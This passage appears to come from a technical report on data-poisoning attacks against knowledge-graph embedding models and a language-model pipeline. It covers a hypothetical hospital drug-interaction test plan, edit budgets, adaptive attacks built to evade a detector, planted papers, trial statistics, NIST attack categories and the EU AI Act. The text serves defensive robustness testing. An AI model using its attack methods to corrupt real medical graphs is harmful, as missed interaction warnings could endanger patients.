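Replacing heads and relations did the least harm. On most graphs, accuracy fell clearly only at rates of 32% or 64%, although the accuracy of MuRE and Keci on FB15k-237 began to fall at a rate of 8%. Adding noise to the vectors lowered accuracy on the two smallest graphs at rates of 1% or 2%, and on the others only at much higher rates. Inverting labels brought MRR close to zero on the three larger graphs even at a rate of 0.1%.

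These percentages do not measure the same amount of damage. If a query on WN18RR has one right answer, inverting its labels marks the other 40,942 entities as correct, which amounts to adding that many false triples to a graph of 86,835. Kapoor and colleagues calculate that inversion at a rate of 0.1% adds 3.5 million false triples. They conclude that this kind of label attack does not carry over sensibly to knowledge graphs.

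The replacements are also milder than real poisoning. The program corrupts a share of every batch, apparently making a new random choice each time. At a rate of 8%, a given example would then be correct in about 92 of the 100 passes over the data, whereas a planted triple is present in every pass. This may help explain why low corruption rates sometimes raised MRR. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the rise to regularisation, in which a little noise keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

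Papers still use random errors to support broad claims of robustness. *DrKGC* (2025) presents a system that combines a language model with parts of a knowledge graph. When random false triples replaced 20% of WN18RR's training triples, the system's MRR fell by 7.9%, which the paper describes as demonstrating robustness. This is useful evidence about careless data entry but weak evidence about sabotage, since single chosen deletions did far more damage to their targets on the same graph.

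### Robustness and four other properties

A model can also fail without any attack. Sharma and colleagues group five properties under the term "resilience". The table shows how they apply to a knowledge graph of drugs.

| Property | What should stay similar | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation consistency | Loss on the training graph and on a different one | Predict interactions of newly approved drugs |
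| Distribution adaptation | Loss before and after a limited change in the graph's make-up | Add a year of new drugs and studies |
| In-distribution generalisation | Loss on any two parts of the same graph | Compare cancer drugs with antibiotics |
| Robustness | Results before and after small changes, accidental or deliberate | Add errors and adversarial edits |
| Stability with missing data | Loss on the full graph and on an incomplete copy | Hide some of each drug's known effects |

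In a literature search that ended in September 2024, Sharma and colleagues found that nearly all work on embedding models concerned robustness. They found one paper on in-distribution generalisation and none on the other three properties. Most of the work on deliberate attacks proposed attacks, and they found only one paper that developed a defence.

The definitions require a difference or ratio in loss to stay within a threshold ε, but they do not specify ε. Any model with a bounded loss passes if ε is large enough, so the definitions are usable as tests only once a tester has chosen a value. Most of them also use average loss, which can stay within the limit even when 200 answers about blood thinners are wrong. The comparison between parts of the graph can reveal such errors if the tester makes the parts small enough.

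### A test plan for a drug-interaction graph

A hospital might have a graph of 2 million triples about drugs, their effects and their interactions. Software looks up recorded interactions, an embedding model predicts unrecorded ones, and a language model writes the answer for a pharmacist. The hospital wants to know whether someone could make the system miss a dangerous combination, such as warfarin (a blood thinner) with fluconazole (an antifungal drug that can increase warfarin's effect).

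The team begins by listing everyone who can change the graph, directly or through another source. Each route gets its own edit budget.

| Who can write | Type of edit | Practical limit | Budget for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a paper that the extractor reads | Additions | Two papers, up to ten triples each | 20 |
| Someone using a pharmacist's account | Additions and deletions | 40 edits a day, with a review every five days | 200 |
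| Supplier of the licensed drug database | Any | 5,000 changes in a weekly update | 5,000 |

A budget of 1%, which is common in research, would allow 20,000 edits. That is 1,000 times as many as the papers' author can make and four times as many as the supplier can make in a week.

Next, pharmacists list the queries for which a wrong answer could seriously harm a patient. If there are 3,000, the team tests a random sample of 300. It also tests hand-picked queries whose top answer only narrowly outscores the runner-up or has few supporting triples, and reports those results separately because these queries are not representative. The attacks should try to create false warnings as well as suppress real ones, since a false warning could keep a patient from a drug they need.

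For recorded interactions, the team also has to test the lookup. Deleting the triple for warfarin and fluconazole removes the warning at once, whatever the embedding model has learned. The test should check that comparing the graph with yesterday's copy raises an alert and that someone restores the triple.

Every attack then runs at the same budget. For the author of the papers, the team compares four versions of the graph:

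- one without any edits
- one with 20 random additions near each target
- one with 20 additions from the strongest published attack
- one with 20 additions from an adaptive attack, whose designer knows the detector and discards any triple it would flag

The randomly added triples should use the same relations as the adversarially chosen ones, so that any difference in effect reflects which triples were chosen rather than their relation types.

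The team trains each version with the same five seeds. It could count an answer as overturned if it is right in at least four of the five unedited runs and wrong in at least four of the five edited ones. If an answer is right half the time regardless of the edits, comparing one unedited run with one edited run would count it as a successful attack 25% of the time, while the stricter rule would do so 3.5% of the time. The rule misses answers that go from reliable to erratic, so the team should list those too.

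Attacking each query separately would take 300 × 3 × 5 = 4,500 training runs, plus five on the unedited graph. At ten minutes each, that is about 750 hours on one GPU. Attacking ten unrelated queries at a time reduces this to 455 runs, or about 76 hours, but any wider effect of the edits then reaches all ten answers at once. The team can skip trials for any answer that a certificate covers against the edits being tested.

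### How many trials are enough

Suppose that none of the 300 attacks succeeds. If the true success rate were p and the trials were independent, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The result is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the bound after n trials without a success is 3/n. With 30 trials it is about 10%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

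The bound applies only to the tested attack, with its budget and its way of choosing targets. A better attack could succeed far more often. A low rate is also less reassuring when the attacker picks the target. If 1% of the 3,000 critical answers are vulnerable, an attacker with a good surrogate may be able to find one of those 30.

Trials that share a training run are not fully independent. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation within a group. For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the 300 trials count as about 158 independent ones, and the bound rises to 1.9%. Testing one query with five seeds does not give five independent trials either, because all five test the same answer.

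A small test can also reject a good system. Suppose the upper bound must stay below 1%. With 300 independent trials, a single successful attack pushes it to about 1.6%, so the system must withstand every attack to pass. A system with a true rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time. With 3,000 trials, up to 20 successful attacks are allowed, and the same system would pass about 92% of the time.

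### The whole pipeline, pass limits and retests

Inserting triples directly into the graph skips several steps at which an attack could fail, and the GraphRAG experiments showed that merging and summarising text can weaken planted claims. The team should therefore also plant papers in a private copy of the whole system. Suppose it plants 40 papers. The extractor might turn 24 into the intended triples, the filter might let 18 of those through, the retrained model might change its answer in six cases, and the language model might repeat the false answer in five of them.

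The attack then succeeds with 12.5% of the papers. Testing the embedding model alone would give a success rate of 33% (six out of 18) and would not show that the extractor stopped the most attacks. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries five papers has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once.

The team should write down its pass limits before it sees any results, along with the attacks, queries and seeds. Otherwise it will be tempted to settle on whatever limits the system happens to meet. For this graph, the limits might be:

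- an upper bound of 1% on dangerous interactions missed because of an attack
- a drop of no more than 0.01 in MRR for any group of drugs
- detection of at least half of the adaptive edits, with no more than one false alarm per 1,000 triples
- restoration of a deleted warning within an hour

Someone should also decide in advance what happens if part of the system fails the test. If the embedding model fails but the lookup passes, the hospital could launch the lookup alone. If the developers fix the fault and try again, they need new test queries, since they may have tuned the system to the old ones.

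A pass applies only to the version the team tested. If the team adds a data source, switches extractors or changes who can edit the graph, it needs to run the full test again. After a routine weekly update, it may be enough to retrain once and check the 300 critical answers, with a pharmacist reviewing each one that changed. Some answers will have changed because medical knowledge changed, so the team also needs to update the answer key.

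### NIST's taxonomy and the EU AI Act

The plan fits the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The threat model described at the start has similar parts. The table matches NIST's main categories to attacks on the drug graph.

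| NIST category | Example |
|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Edits that lower accuracy across the graph |
| Targeted poisoning | Edits that hide one interaction |
| Backdoor poisoning | Edits that change the answer whenever a query contains a chosen pattern |
| Model poisoning | Altered vectors from a partner hospital, if several train together |
| Evasion | A misleading query to an unaltered system |
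| Indirect prompt injection | Planted text that the language model reads when it answers |

The taxonomy also covers attacks on privacy, which this plan leaves out. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance and sets no passing thresholds, so a hospital can use it to look for gaps in a test but not to decide whether a system is safe enough.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. It also calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 9 requires providers to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance and test their systems against them before release.

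These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The first date applies to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the second to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A tool that warns about drug interactions for individual patients would probably be a medical device, so the August 2028 date is more likely to apply to the hospital's supplier.

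Article 15 refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties", which clearly covers someone who steals a pharmacist's password. It is less clear whether it covers a pharmacist who misuses their own account, or an editor of an open graph such as Wikidata, who is allowed to make changes. The test plan should include attacks by both the pharmacist and the editor, because a false triple has the same effect on the model whoever enters it.
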